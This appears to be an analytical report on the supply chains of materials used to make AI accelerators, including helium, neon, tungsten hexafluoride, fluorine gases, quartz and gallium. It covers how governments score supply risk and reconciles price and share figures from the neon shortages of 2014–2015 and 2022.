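Helium is used to check that EUV equipment is airtight, as the vacuum supplier Pfeiffer Vacuum describes in *EUV (Extreme Ultra Violet) Lithography*. It may have other small uses inside the machine, but little evidence supports the idea that EUV depends on helium for cooling. A helium shortage would still affect the most advanced chips, because wafers printed with EUV, like other wafers, go on to etching machines that use helium.

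### Tungsten hexafluoride and molybdenum

Tungsten hexafluoride is useful because it is a gas at normal room temperature and can reach the bottom of a deep, narrow hole. There it reacts with hydrogen:

WF₆ + 3 H₂ → W + 6 HF

Sputtering tends to close the top of such a hole before it fills the bottom. Copper deposited from a plating bath fills holes well, but copper contaminates silicon, so chipmakers keep it away from the transistors.

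Processors need tungsten for their contacts. DRAM makers, including the producers of HBM, use it in contacts and in word lines, the wires that select a row of memory cells. In flash memory, the word lines are sheets of metal stacked in hundreds of layers, so chips with more layers need more tungsten. DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026) attributes the tight supply of WF6, the tungsten gas, to AI servers and advanced memory.

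Molybdenum is beginning to replace some of this tungsten, more for its performance than because tungsten is scarce. Fluorine from the tungsten gas can damage the surrounding insulator, so chipmakers first line the hole with a barrier, usually titanium nitride, which conducts poorly. In a wire 20 nm wide, a 3 nm barrier on each side would take up 30% of the width. Chipmakers can deposit molybdenum from a compound without fluorine, often with no barrier. Lam introduced a production machine for this in 2025, and Micron adopted the metal in flash memory.

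Logic and DRAM are harder to convert to molybdenum, and tungsten still fills many of their contacts. A plant that switches has to buy different deposition equipment and develop new recipes. Molybdenum can therefore reduce demand for tungsten hexafluoride over several years, but a plant without the equipment couldn't switch to it during a shortage.

### Krypton and xenon in flash memory

A krypton fluoride laser prints patterns on chips, and krypton is indispensable to it because it is part of the molecule that emits the light. A plasma etches the holes in memory chips, and krypton and xenon supply it with heavy ions. A krypton atom weighs about twice as much as an argon atom and a xenon atom more than three times as much, which changes how the ions strike the bottom of a hole. The JRC briefing mixes up the two processes when it places krypton and xenon in "excimer lasers" for etching memory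 chips.

This matters most in flash memory, where the maker must etch holes straight through the whole stack of layers. Argon is the natural substitute in the etching plasma, but the etching might be slower or the holes less straight, and the maker would need to redevelop the recipe.

Semiconductors now account for 67% of krypton use and 36% of xenon use in the United States, according to Goodin. The JRC, using 2017 data for the EU, found that most krypton went into insulated windows and only a small share into semiconductors, though it expected memory makers to need much more. The two sets of figures cover different regions and years, so they can't establish a trend.

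As with neon, other buyers could give up some of their gas. Window makers can use argon instead of krypton, and LED lamps can replace halogen lamps filled with krypton or xenon.

### Hydrofluoric acid and other fluorine compounds

Hydrofluoric acid removes silicon dioxide by turning it into a compound that dissolves in water:

SiO₂ + 6 HF → H₂SiF₆ + 2 H₂O

The reaction works because fluorine bonds to silicon more strongly than oxygen does. Other common acids leave the oxide almost untouched. In some steps, chipmakers can replace the liquid with hydrogen fluoride vapour or a plasma of nitrogen trifluoride and ammonia, but these also supply fluorine, which has no good substitute for removing the oxide.

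In plasma etching, chlorine and bromine compounds remove silicon well, but chipmakers rely on gases made of carbon and fluorine to etch silicon dioxide. The fluorine removes the oxide, while carbon-rich residue protects the sides of the hole so that it deepens without widening. Environmental concern about PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds, has given the industry a reason to seek alternatives. TechInsights' *Beyond the Resist* recommends replacing some liquid lithography materials but describes substitution in plasma etching as "not yet mature".

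Plants also need fluorine to clean their deposition chambers. The Enigmatic Consulting tutorial describes a process in which silicon dioxide forms on the chamber walls as well as on the wafer. If the coating gets too thick, flakes can fall off and ruin chips. Hexafluoroethane, an older cleaning gas, works at a reasonable speed only when ions bombard the surface, which hardly happens at the walls. Nitrogen trifluoride produces plenty of single fluorine atoms, which remove the coating without ion bombardment. Pure fluorine can do the same but is more dangerous to handle. Without any such gas, the deposition machines would soon be too dirty to use.

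### Quartz for growing silicon crystals

Wafer makers melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C in fused quartz crucibles. The molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible wall, so impurities in the quartz can end up in the crystal. The crucible also softens in the heat and usually cracks when it cools, so wafer makers need a steady supply of new ones.

CTech's *The AI revolution has a supply chain problem* lists ultra-pure quartz, which comes from a small number of American mines, among the bottlenecks for AI hardware. Quartz is abundant, but few deposits are pure enough. Manufacturers can make silica synthetically from purified silicon compounds, and some crucibles for melting silicon already have a synthetic inner layer. Synthetic silica costs more, and replacing natural quartz entirely would require new production capacity. Float-zone growth melts part of a silicon rod without a crucible, but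 it is impractical for the 300 mm wafers that advanced plants use.

A failure of quartz supply would affect every silicon chip, though not immediately. Crucible makers stock quartz, wafer makers stock crucibles, and chip plants stock wafers, so each would have some time before running out.

### Gallium, germanium and indium phosphide

Gallium, germanium and indium phosphide often appear in the same lists as helium and tungsten, but they matter mostly outside the accelerator's silicon.

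Gallium's clearest role is in power supply. Electricity passes through several converters on its way from the grid to a processor, and gallium nitride transistors can switch quickly while losing little energy. Intal and Ebong (2026) conclude in *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* that the best material depends on the conversion stage. Gallium nitride does best at high switching frequencies and low to medium voltages, silicon carbide suits high voltages and heavy loads, and ordinary silicon remains competitive where cost matters more than size.

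A data centre without gallium nitride would still work, but it would waste more electricity. For illustration, suppose power passes through four conversion stages that are each 98% efficient, so that 92.2% of it is delivered. If each stage falls to 97%, the total drops to 88.5%, and the data centre needs about 4% more electricity for the same computing. A missing batch of processors would instead reduce the amount of computing it could do.

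Optical links are harder to protect from shortages. Silicon emits light very inefficiently, so the lasers that send data through long glass fibres usually contain indium phosphide. Silicon photonics, which puts optical parts on a silicon chip, generally needs such a laser too. Copper cables can carry data over a few metres and gallium arsenide lasers can cover roughly a hundred metres, but longer high-speed links have no comparable replacement for indium phosphide.

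Germanium goes into the light detectors of silicon photonics and the core of optical fibre. Many transistors in logic chips also contain silicon-germanium. The newest transistor designs begin as alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, and the chipmaker then etches away the silicon-germanium. The layers are only nanometres thick, so a processor maker needs very little germanium and could presumably outbid most other users.

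### Which part of an AI system would stop

This table shows what would happen if a material disappeared altogether and stocks ran out. Real disruptions are usually partial. For instance, ten weeks into the 2026 helium disruption, Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production.

| Material | Part of an AI system affected | Substitute |
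|---|---|---|
| Helium | Logic, HBM and storage | None ready for wafer cooling; nitrogen or argon in some other uses |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Logic, HBM and storage | Molybdenum, already in some flash memory |
| Krypton and xenon for etching | Storage | Argon, probably with worse results |
| Krypton for lasers | Layers printed at 248 nm in any chip | None in the same laser |
| Hydrofluoric acid and fluorine gases | Logic, HBM and storage | One fluorine compound for another in some steps; mostly no fluorine-free option |
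| High-purity quartz | All silicon chips, after a delay | Synthetic silica, at higher cost |
| Gallium | Power supply and short optical links | Silicon or silicon carbide for power; copper for the shortest links |
| Germanium | Optical links; thin layers in logic | Indium-based detectors for some links; none ready for advanced logic |
| Indium phosphide | Long optical links | Copper or gallium arsenide lasers over short distances only |

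An accelerator needs both its processor and its HBM to work, so losing either stops production of the whole module. A shortage of flash memory is easier to work around because data centres can move some of their data to slower hard disks. Without optical links, accelerators would still run, but operators could not join them into the large clusters that train the biggest models.

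## Who produces these materials and how governments score the risk

A chip plant that loses a supplier needs another producer of the same material. Official statistics identify helium producers fairly well but are poor for neon. Governments use the same kind of data to decide which materials to call critical.

### Neon from steelworks

The crude gas from a steelworks' air separation unit is typically only about half neon. According to the JRC, capturing neon takes different equipment from capturing krypton and xenon, because neon leaves the unit with the nitrogen while the other two leave with the oxygen. A steelworks that already sells krypton therefore can't simply switch to neon when the price rises.

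A gas may be captured in one country and purified in another. Ukraine became a centre for neon purification because the Soviet Union had equipped the air separation units at its steel mills to capture rare gases, and Ukrainian companies later learned to purify neon to better than 99.999%. One of them, Ingas in Mariupol, used crude neon from Russian steelworks. After Russia's invasion closed the Ukrainian plants in 2022, Russian crude neon was reportedly released into the air for lack of storage, while chipmakers worried about running out of purified neon.

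### Helium from natural gas

Natural gas typically contains 0.04 to 3% helium, according to the industry article *Helium* (2026). When companies liquefy natural gas for export, as in Qatar, they also do much of the work of separating the helium. Methane turns liquid at about −162 °C, but helium stays a gas down to −269 °C, so it collects in the gas left over. In 2025, nine US plants made crude helium, which is 60 to 80% pure, and others refined it to the 99.997% purity that the trade calls Grade A.

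To ship helium by sea, the producer liquefies it and loads it into an insulated container. Heat slowly leaks in and the pressure builds, so the container has to arrive within weeks or the helium starts to escape. Helium can be stored long-term underground, and Goodin counts three such sites in Texas. Neon is easier to keep because it can travel as compressed gas in cylinders.

*Helium* argues that anything that stops liquefaction immediately cuts helium output, with no other way to recover the gas. That is true of producers like Qatar. Some newly explored deposits elsewhere contain helium without oil or natural gas, but they are still a minor source.

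### Which countries produce what

The helium shares below come from Goodin's output figures for 2025. The figures for gallium, tungsten and fluorspar are approximate and are based on US Geological Survey (USGS) data for 2024. Estimates for germanium vary more.

| Material | Leading producers | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Helium | United States 44%, Qatar 34%, Russia 10%, Algeria 6% | Output |
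| Neon | United States 14%; no country breakdown for the rest | Output |
| Neon | China 52%, EU 22%; the rest mainly in the United States and Ukraine | Number of purification plants, 2017 |
| Gallium | China about 99% | Primary output before final refining |
| Germanium | China, from about 60% to over 80% | Refined output |
| Tungsten | China a little over 80% | Mine output |
| Fluorspar (the ore for hydrogen fluoride) | China around 60% | Mine output |

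Gallium is a by-product of bauxite and zinc, and germanium is a by-product of zinc and coal ash, according to the official US list of critical minerals (Federal Register, 2025). Tungsten and fluorspar are mined in their own right, so a high price gives their producers a direct reason to mine more.

Even the good helium figures can mislead. The American total includes helium extracted in Canada and sent to the United States for purification. Capacity can also be a poor guide to output. Russia's Amur plant has a design capacity of about 60 million cubic metres a year, but the whole country produced 18 million in 2025.

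U.S. neon imports rose from the equivalent of 33% of consumption in 2021 to 52% in 2025, mostly because consumption grew while domestic sales slipped.

### Do the neon figures add up?

Techcet, a market-research firm, estimated that chip production used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, according to a Reuters story on TechCentral. That is about 600 million litres at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, where a litre of neon weighs 0.9 grams. The German Mineral Resources Agency, whose estimates the JRC used, put world output in 2017 at 720 million litres of crude neon, enough for about 360 million litres of pure gas.

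Chipmakers can't use more pure neon than the world produces unless they draw on stocks, so either output grew by at least two thirds in four years or one of the estimates is wrong. Some growth is plausible, since high prices in 2015 gave producers a reason to invest. But laser makers responded to those prices by cutting the amount of neon their lasers need by 25 to 70%, which should have held demand down.

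If chips use three quarters of the world's neon, as the JRC estimates, 600 million litres for chips implies a total of 800 million, which is the total Goodin gives for both 2024 and 2025. This match is weaker evidence for the 600 million figure than it seems, because Techcet supplied some of Goodin's data.

South Korea provides a more independent check. A plant due to open there in 2022 had a capacity of 22 million litres a year, which the JRC equated to 16% of the country's demand. This implies a total demand of about 138 million litres a year, which is 38% of the German figure for pure neon but 23% of Techcet's. Techcet's figure fits better, because South Korea has roughly a fifth of the world's chipmaking capacity.

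The gap between the neon estimates looks even odder next to the figures for krypton and xenon. The German estimates imply about 120 million litres of krypton and 12 million of xenon in 2017, and Goodin's figures for 2025 are 110 million and 12 million. For both neon estimates to be right, neon output would have had to more than double while output of the other two hardly changed. Another possibility is that Goodin's 800 million includes some crude gas, which would put it close to the German 720 million.

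### Ukraine's share of the neon supply

Estimates of Ukraine's share before the 2022 invasion ran from 40 to 70%. The companies' own figures help to explain the spread. Ingas told Reuters that it had produced 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month, and its competitor Cryoin, in Odesa, had produced roughly 10,000 to 15,000. Over a full year, the two would have made 300 to 420 million litres. Their share depends heavily on the total used for comparison:

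| Comparison figure | Million litres a year | Share of Ingas and Cryoin |
|---|---|---|
| Pure neon output, 2017 (German estimate) | 360 | 83–117% |
| Neon used for chips, 2021 (Techcet) | 600 | 50–70% |
| Crude neon output, 2017 (German estimate) | 720 | 42–58% |
| Neon output, 2025 (Goodin) | 800 | 38–53% |

None of these figures is a proper estimate of Ukraine's market share, because the years don't match and Ukraine had a third, lesser-known supplier. But two people who agree on what the two plants produced could still arrive at 40% and 70%. The first row is close to impossible, since China, the EU and the United States were also purifying neon. That is another reason to doubt that 360 million litres describes the 2021 market.

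Only about 75% of Ingas's neon went to the chip industry. If all of Cryoin's did, the two companies supplied 42 to 60% of the neon that chipmakers used. Reuters put the share at 45 to 54%, based on figures from the companies and Techcet. It is therefore reasonable to say that Ukraine supplied about half, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

### Why the numbers disagree

Most neon contracts are confidential, so outsiders estimate the market from interviews, plant lists and occasional company statements. These estimates can easily differ because they count neon at different stages of production. When Ingas purified Russian crude, for example, the same neon counted as Russian when crude and Ukrainian once purified. One estimate that the JRC cites puts Ukraine's share of the world's crude rare gases at only 10% and Russia's at 15%, but Ukraine's share of purified neon could still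 be much larger.

Customs records are of limited use for identifying who supplies each gas, because the international code for rare gases other than argon groups helium, neon, krypton and xenon together. The EU records helium separately but combines the other three, whether crude or purified. Their combined trade value is hard to interpret because their prices differ so much. In Germany in 2018, a litre of xenon cost about €11 and a litre of krypton about €0.10, so one litre of xenon added as much to the total as about 110 litres of krypton.

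South Korea is the only major importer that reports imports of each gas separately. Ukraine and Russia together supplied 34% of its neon imports by value from 2019 to 2021, and China was the largest supplier. A country's chip industry can evidently depend much less on Ukraine than the world average.

Ukraine reportedly supplied 90% of the semiconductor-grade neon used in the United States, although imports met only a third of total U.S. neon demand in 2021. Both figures could be right if chipmakers used about a third of the neon and imported nearly all of it, while American producers supplied lamp makers and other customers.

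### How purity changes the picture

A country's share of production also depends on how pure the material is. Roussilhe and colleagues compared ordinary industrial grades with chip grades, using purity levels from suppliers' catalogues, patents and technical papers. Silicon, germanium and gallium have to be far purer for chips than for other uses, unlike copper and neon. The researchers also estimate that the chip industry now uses more than 85% of the non-radioactive elements.

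The leading producer of a raw material may have little control over the finished one. In 2023, China made more than 90% of the world's polysilicon, the refined material used to grow crystals. But it had almost no share of the market for single-crystal wafers, which came from only about 35 factories worldwide. A table of quartz or silicon production would not show this gap.

Roussilhe and colleagues mapped neon purification plants, crude-gas plants and steelworks, and found that the main production sites were at steelworks in China. The steel industry bears most of the cost of separating the air, which helps explain why a very pure gas can be cheap.

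However, the map is out of date because its plant list dates from 2018. Ukraine's purifiers closed in 2022, and South Korea was preparing to open its first plant that year, although the study argues that the list's age need not matter because the industry changes slowly. The purity levels are those that suppliers advertise, since chipmakers keep their actual requirements secret.

### Measuring concentration

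The usual measure of how far a few producers dominate a market is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of their squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

With shares in per cent, H is 10,000 if one country produces everything and close to zero if production is spread evenly over very many. Squaring gives the large producers most of the weight. For helium in 2025, Goodin's figures give

43.8² + 34.1² + 9.7² + 5.9² + 3.2² + 1.6² + 1.6² ≈ 3,200

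The last three terms are for Canada, China and Poland. A market with three equal producers would score about 3,300, so helium production is quite concentrated. Gallium production is far more concentrated, since China's share alone contributes about 9,800 to its score.

The index depends on whose supply it measures. Sanctions bar the EU and the United States from importing Russian helium, and excluding Russia's output raises the index to about 3,800. Taiwan's rare-gas imports, nearly 88% of them from Qatar in 2025, score above 7,700, so Taiwanese chipmakers were much more exposed than the world index suggests.

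Neon shows how much the method depends on the data. No country breakdown is published for 86% of neon output, so the index could be anywhere from about 200, if that output came from a great many countries, to 7,600, if it all came from one.

### How the EU and the United States choose critical materials

The EU builds this index into its official definition. Under the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, a material is critical if it scores at least 2.8 for economic importance and at least 1 for supply risk. Economic importance reflects the value added by the European industries that use the material. The formula for supply risk is roughly

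risk = [H(world) × IR/2 + H(EU) × (1 − IR/2)] × (1 − R) × S

H(world) covers global producers and H(EU) covers the countries that supply the EU. Both give extra weight to badly governed countries and account for trade barriers. IR is the share of EU demand met by imports, R is the share met by recycling, and S is lower for materials with good substitutes.

The USGS used a similar approach for its earlier lists but now estimates losses in dollars. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, modelled more than 1,200 disruptions of 84 mineral commodities. In each one, a single country stops supplying the United States for a year. If n is the fraction of the available supply that this removes, the new price relative to the old one, p, follows from

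n = p^a − p^b

Here a is the price elasticity of supply and b is the price elasticity of demand, which is negative. If other producers run out of spare capacity, the price rises further until demand falls to match supply. The USGS then uses a model of 402 industries to estimate the loss to US gross domestic product (GDP) and multiplies that loss by the probability of the disruption.

In the model, for example, a halt in Russian exports would raise the price of palladium by 24%, reduce the available quantity by about 5%, and cost $991 million. The estimated probability of this scenario is 4.1%, so it adds about $40 million to palladium's expected loss. A mineral qualifies for the list if its total expected loss exceeds $2 million or if the country depends on a single domestic producer.

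Gallium has an expected loss of $1,419 million, partly because Nassar and colleagues set the probability at 100% where China had already announced restrictions. At 4%, the average probability for all scenarios, gallium's China scenario would still have an expected loss of $57 million, well above the threshold. In the model, about 87% of gallium's loss comes from its users producing less rather than paying higher prices. For tungsten, higher prices cost users $569 million and lost output costs them $191 million. Gains to American producers offset some of this.

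These results come from a model and provide little information about AI accelerators in particular. In the gallium results, the semiconductor industry has the largest loss, but in the statistics that industry includes LEDs and solar cells as well as processors. In the tungsten results, makers of cutting tools and similar machinery lose the most.

The US Department of Energy keeps a separate list for energy technologies, a category wide enough to include computing. Pillsbury's *Department of Energy 2026 Critical Materials Assessment* (2025) gives the department's proposed weights for the supply-risk score: 40% for basic availability, 20% each for producer diversity and political factors, and 10% each for competing demand and dependence on other markets. Neon's supply responds slowly to prices mainly because it is a by-product. The score counts this under dependence on other markets, so it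 would have little effect on neon's total.

The three lists give different answers for the same materials:

| Material | EU list (2024) | USGS list (2025) | Expected annual US loss | Energy Department list (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Yes | No | −$1 million (a small gain) | Yes |
| Neon | No | No | Not modelled | No |
| Gallium | Yes | Yes | $1,419 million | Yes |
| Germanium | Yes | Yes | $814 million | No |
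| Tungsten | Yes | Yes | $544 million | No |
| Fluorspar | Yes | Yes | $14 million | Yes, as fluorine |

The USGS can list materials at the request of other government departments, regardless of model results. According to the Federal Register, this is why the 2025 list includes arsenic, tellurium, metallurgical coal, uranium and phosphate.

### Why helium left one American list and joined another

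Helium was on the 2018 USGS list. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that later lists omitted it because officials considered the domestic supply secure. The 2025 model supports that view under its own assumptions. The United States exports far more helium than it imports, so if a foreign supplier fails, American producers gain from higher prices. The model's expected loss for the chip industry rounds to zero, and it lists sporting goods as the hardest-hit industry.

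The Energy Department left helium out in 2023 for a different reason. It considered only materials that end up in the finished product, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List* explains. The department said it might reconsider. In June 2025, when it asked for comments on its next assessment, it gave helium as an example of a material that factories need even though their products don't contain it.

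On October 23, 2026, the Department of Energy designated helium as a critical material. Its announcement, *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026), cites the lack of substitutes in many chipmaking uses and demand that is growing faster than production. It also lists limited refining capacity and slow permits as constraints on American output. The USGS expects world helium capacity to stay roughly level from 2025 to 2029, which could tighten the market if demand keeps rising.

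War had severely cut Qatari exports by the time of the announcement, which doesn't mention Qatar. St. John reports that the designation makes more federal financing available to helium producers and brings closer government monitoring. New plants will still take time to build.

The two American decisions conflict less than they appear to because the agencies asked different questions. The USGS asked whether a foreign cutoff would hurt the US economy, while the Energy Department asked whether an essential material faced a high risk of disruption. Even if a country is a net exporter of helium, its chipmakers can pay more when Qatar stops shipping.

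### What the scores cannot predict

The probabilities in the USGS model come largely from countries' past use of export bans, quotas and licences, so a high score is not a forecast. Despite Russia's recent conflicts with the West, the model gives it a probability of only about 4% for palladium because it has seldom restricted mineral exports. Past trade barriers are even less useful for predicting when a missile will hit a gas plant or a war will close a shipping route.

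The model also simulates losing only one country's supply at a time. Nassar and colleagues point out that losing Russian and South African palladium together would be much worse than losing either alone, because each would otherwise make up for the loss of the other. The same problem would arise if a war cut off Qatari helium while Russia was restricting its own helium exports.

Company reports can reveal risks that national statistics miss. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from the documents of five companies, including the gas supplier Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. Trade restrictions ranked as the main risk across the companies, partly because the scoring gave geopolitical risks extra weight from the start. The method's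 risk rankings agreed only moderately with those of experts, with an average correlation of 0.55.

No official score measures how much approved gas a particular chip plant has in storage. The USGS model assumes that other countries' output could go to American buyers, and that the United States would lose the same proportion of its supply as every other country except the one restricting supply. But a plant may have to wait months to qualify a new source, and one with a secure contract may lose no supply.

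For AI hardware, the location of the chip plants matters as much as any of this. The USGS model measures what American industries lose when they can't get a mineral. If a helium shortage stopped chip production in Taiwan, American AI companies would be short of accelerators, but helium's score doesn't include that loss.

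## The neon shortages of 2014–2015 and 2022

Ukrainian neon became scarce after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and again after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both times the price rose many times over, and analysts warned that chip plants might have to stop. There is no well-documented case of a plant stopping for lack of neon during either shortage.

The two episodes are rough natural experiments because the chip industry's demand for gas did not cause the wars. The 2022 episode is harder to interpret because China's steel industry slowed just before the invasion and chip sales slumped soon after.

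### What stopped in 2014

DeCarlo and Goodman estimate that Ukraine supplied about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014. The largest purifiers, Cryoin and Iceblick, were in Odesa, far from the fighting that broke out in the east that spring. But delayed shipments and trouble at the Russian border further reduced an already tight supply. gasworld's *The Rare Gases Roller-Coaster Fueled by Volatile Markets* dates the severe cut in supply to July 2014. Its author had followed these gases for almost 40 years and had seen four shortages of xenon and two of krypton, but never one of neon.

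The laser maker Cymer gives the best indication of the size of the shortage. Its account on Photonics Online says that chipmakers faced supply cuts of at least 15% and that gas suppliers in Japan expected to run out by the end of August 2015. That would have shut down all Japanese chip production, but it didn't happen. Cymer had some reason to exaggerate a crisis it helped solve. Even so, 15% is far less than Ukraine's 70% share, so most Ukrainian neon was probably still reaching its customers.

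### How far the price rose in 2014–2015

Published figures for the price rise range from 60% to a hundredfold. The lowest, from SPIE, is probably a misprint, because DeCarlo and Goodman put the rise after the annexation at over 600%. Electronics360's *Neon Gas Skyrockets* (2015) and Semiconductor Digest both report that a 6,000-litre bottle went from about $1,000 to $6,000. That is a rise of 500%, but "six times" could easily be misreported as "600%". The JRC cites the German report *Edelgase* (Elsner, 2018) for a twentyfold rise in the annual price between 2013 and 2015. The highest figure, a rise of "up to" 100 times, comes from gasworld's *Another volatile year for rare gases* (2016).

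| Reported price as a multiple of the old one | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Price after the annexation (probably a misprint) | SPIE |
| 3.4 | Average value of Ukraine's rare-gas exports, 2014 to 2015 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| 6 | A 6,000-litre bottle, 2014 to late 2015 | Electronics360; Semiconductor Digest |
| Over 7 | Peak after the annexation | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| Up to 10 | Gas prices during the shortage | Photonics Online |
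| About 20 | Annual price, 2013 to 2015 | JRC |
| Up to 100 | Highest price | gasworld |

Most of these figures can be true at once, because long-term contracts kept much of the gas at its old price. Ukrainian exporters received an average of $51 per cubic metre in 2014 and $174 in 2015. If they had sold an eighth of their gas in 2015 at 20 times the old price and the rest at $51, the average would have been about $172. Selling 2 to 3% at 100 times the old price would have produced a similar average.

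Most of the increase in neon's average export value came in 2015, when the gas had been scarce for months. The average was $52 in 2013 and $51 in 2014. Reuters, in a story on TechCentral, placed the 600% price jump in the run-up to the annexation of Crimea, but any jump that early can have affected only a few spot sales.

But the export series also covers other rare gases. Xenon's price tripled between 2012 and 2015, which may account for part of the rise to $174. By 2021 the series had reached $228 per cubic metre, while South Korea was paying only about $52 for imported neon.

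### How the first shortage ended

New plants, mostly in China, started up in early 2016 and added about 20% to the neon supply, according to gasworld. High prices had also led laser makers to write gas-saving software, which cut demand by about 20%. If supply had been 15% short, these two changes would have created a surplus of roughly a quarter. Ukraine's average export value fell to $98 in 2016 and $67 in 2017.

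Forecasters expected a slower recovery. Semiconductor Digest thought the problem would last several years. In its *Update on neon shortage 2016 highlighted at the Critical Materials Conference* (2016), the research firm Techcet accepted that stocks bought in late 2015 had lowered prices, but predicted another shortage towards the end of 2016 as suppliers' inventories ran down. The falling export values suggest that this second shortage did not happen.

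The gas company Linde responded with a neon plant in La Porte, Texas. SPIE gives its cost as $250 million and its planned output as 40 million litres a year, about 5% of today's world production. Even at the pre-crisis bottle price, that much neon would bring in less than $7 million a year, so most of the money presumably paid for the air separation plant around it. Linde later merged with its competitor Praxair, and in 2022 DeCarlo and Goodman described the status of the investment as unclear.

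Ukraine's share of the world's neon fell from about 70% to about 50% after 2014. By 2022 ASML reportedly bought only 20% of its neon from Russia and Ukraine, but the United States still imported nearly all its chip-grade neon from Ukraine.

### Neon was already scarce in early 2022

Demand for rare gases was close to world production in 2021, according to the JRC. China then tightened supply further by closing steel plants from September 2021 to March 2022, around the Winter Olympics. China also wanted to reduce its demand for Australian iron ore, according to DeCarlo and Goodman. In China, the price of 99.9% pure neon quadrupled between October 2021 and late February 2022, to more than 1,600 yuan (about $250) per cubic metre. South Korea's average import price in January 2022 was already 106% above its 2021 level, according to *South Korea decides to cancel import tariffs on key gas materials*,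 an article on a gas vendor's website.

Prices had therefore at least doubled before the invasion. Comparisons between the 2022 peak and the 2021 average include this earlier rise and so overstate the effect of the war.

Cryoin stopped work on February 24, the day of the invasion, to protect its staff, and could not fill orders for 13,000 cubic metres in March. Ingas, in besieged Mariupol, and ArNOX, a smaller supplier in Kyiv whose plant was reportedly bombed, also stopped work. Mariupol also lost the source of some of its crude gas, the air separation units at its Azovstal and Ilyich steelworks. In May, after Russia had captured the city, the Taipei Times (2022) wrote that the loss of Azovstal's noble gases had gone largely unexplored.

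From late May, Russia required companies to get special government permission to export neon and other noble gases. The rule was set to last until the end of the year, and Russia later extended it through 2023. The Russian government claimed that Russia supplied 30% of the world's neon, but only about 5% of South Korea's neon imports came from Russia, as Jeong reported for the Korean newspaper Asia Economy. The rule still allowed some exports. In one month in early 2023, all of South Korea's neon imports came from Russia, even though Russia officially classed South Korea as an unfriendly country.

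### What South Korea paid

South Korea's customs data are the best public record of the 2022 shock because they list neon separately. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, used them to calculate that Chinese neon cost $350,000 a tonne in the first quarter and $2.28 million in the second.

Other reports appear to give very different prices because they confuse units. KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing* (2024) says the import price rose from $58 "per liter" in 2021 to $1,612 in 2022. At the 2022 price, South Korea's annual neon consumption of about 138 million litres would have cost more than $220 billion, so the unit must be kilograms. Abachy confirms this, giving an average of $1.9 million a tonne for January to August 2022, 32 times the 2021 average, which puts the 2021 price at about $59 per kilogram.

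KED Global also gives total imports for 2023 as 102,782 litres. If the figure is actually in kilograms, it equals about 114 million litres of gas at atmospheric pressure. Adding the 22 million litres that South Korea's new domestic plant could make gives 136 million, almost exactly the estimated demand. The match is partly luck, since chipmakers were using less gas that year, but no other interpretation of the figure gives a total close to that estimate.

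With the units corrected, the reports fit together fairly well:

| Period | Import price (US dollars per kilogram) | Origin of the gas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 average | 58 | All countries | KED Global |
| March 2022 | About 290 | All countries | Calculated from Jeong |
| April 2022 | 1,300 | All countries | Jeong |
| April 2022 | 1,460 | China | ETNews |
| May 2022 | 2,480 | China | ETNews |
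| June 2022 | 2,900 | China | ETNews |
| 2022 average | 1,612 | All countries | KED Global |
| 2023 average | 163 | All countries | Calculated from KED Global |

Chinese market prices are consistent with this. By late March, neon in China cost more than ten times what it had before the war, according to TechNode. Ten times the pre-war price of 1,600 yuan per cubic metre is about $2,800 per kilogram, close to what South Korea paid for Chinese gas in June. The lag of about three months may reflect the time between ordering the gas and clearing customs.

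### Did the price really fall by 99%?

The widely repeated claim that the price of neon fell 99% within a year appears in *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*, an article that a gas vendor posted in March 2023. The article cites Korean customs data, but the original Korean report is hard to trace. The article's figures, $2.9 million a tonne in June 2022 and $53,700 in early 2023, show a fall of 98%.

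The comparison is also misleading. The June price was for Chinese gas, and the later one was for just 2.4 tonnes from Russia, South Korea's smallest monthly import since October 2014. The 2023 average was $163 per kilogram, about three times the later price. That was 90% below the 2022 average but still nearly three times the 2021 average.

Chipmakers' costs followed a similar path, but later. In mid-2022, a specialty-gas supplier told ETNews that it was still charging its first-quarter price despite the surge in import costs. TheElec, a Korean trade publication, reported in 2023 that chipmakers had paid as much as 30 million won (about $23,000) per 47 litres and that the price had since dropped to 5 million won. The 47 litres must be the volume of a compressed-gas cylinder, since that much neon at ordinary pressure weighs only 42 grams. TheElec described the peak as a twentyfold rise, which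 implies a pre-crisis price of about 1.5 million won. At 5 million won, chipmakers were still paying roughly three times that.

Even at the peak, South Korea's spending on neon was small compared with its chip exports. In May 2022, the country imported a record 17.1 tonnes of Chinese neon for about $42 million. That was about 0.4% of its chip exports in February, which Asia Economy's *Direct Hit from 'Semiconductor Export Plunge'* put at $10.37 billion.

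### How the warnings of 2022 turned out

On March 11, Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told Reuters that chipmakers could be unable to make products for many key customers if their neon stocks ran out by April and they had no orders elsewhere. Those conditions did not hold for the big Korean companies. PC Gamer's *Major chipmakers could weather neon shortages as result of war in Ukraine* reported a more hopeful estimate that large chipmakers could last two months or more.

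The JRC expected severe disruption and higher prices until producers elsewhere added capacity. It also expected a worsening chip shortage, which would probably hurt European manufacturers. It was right about the higher prices, but the chip shortage soon gave way to a glut of memory chips. The contract price of DRAM fell from an average of $3.41 in early 2022 to $1.81 a year later. A large loss of production would normally have raised that price even when demand was weak, though a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

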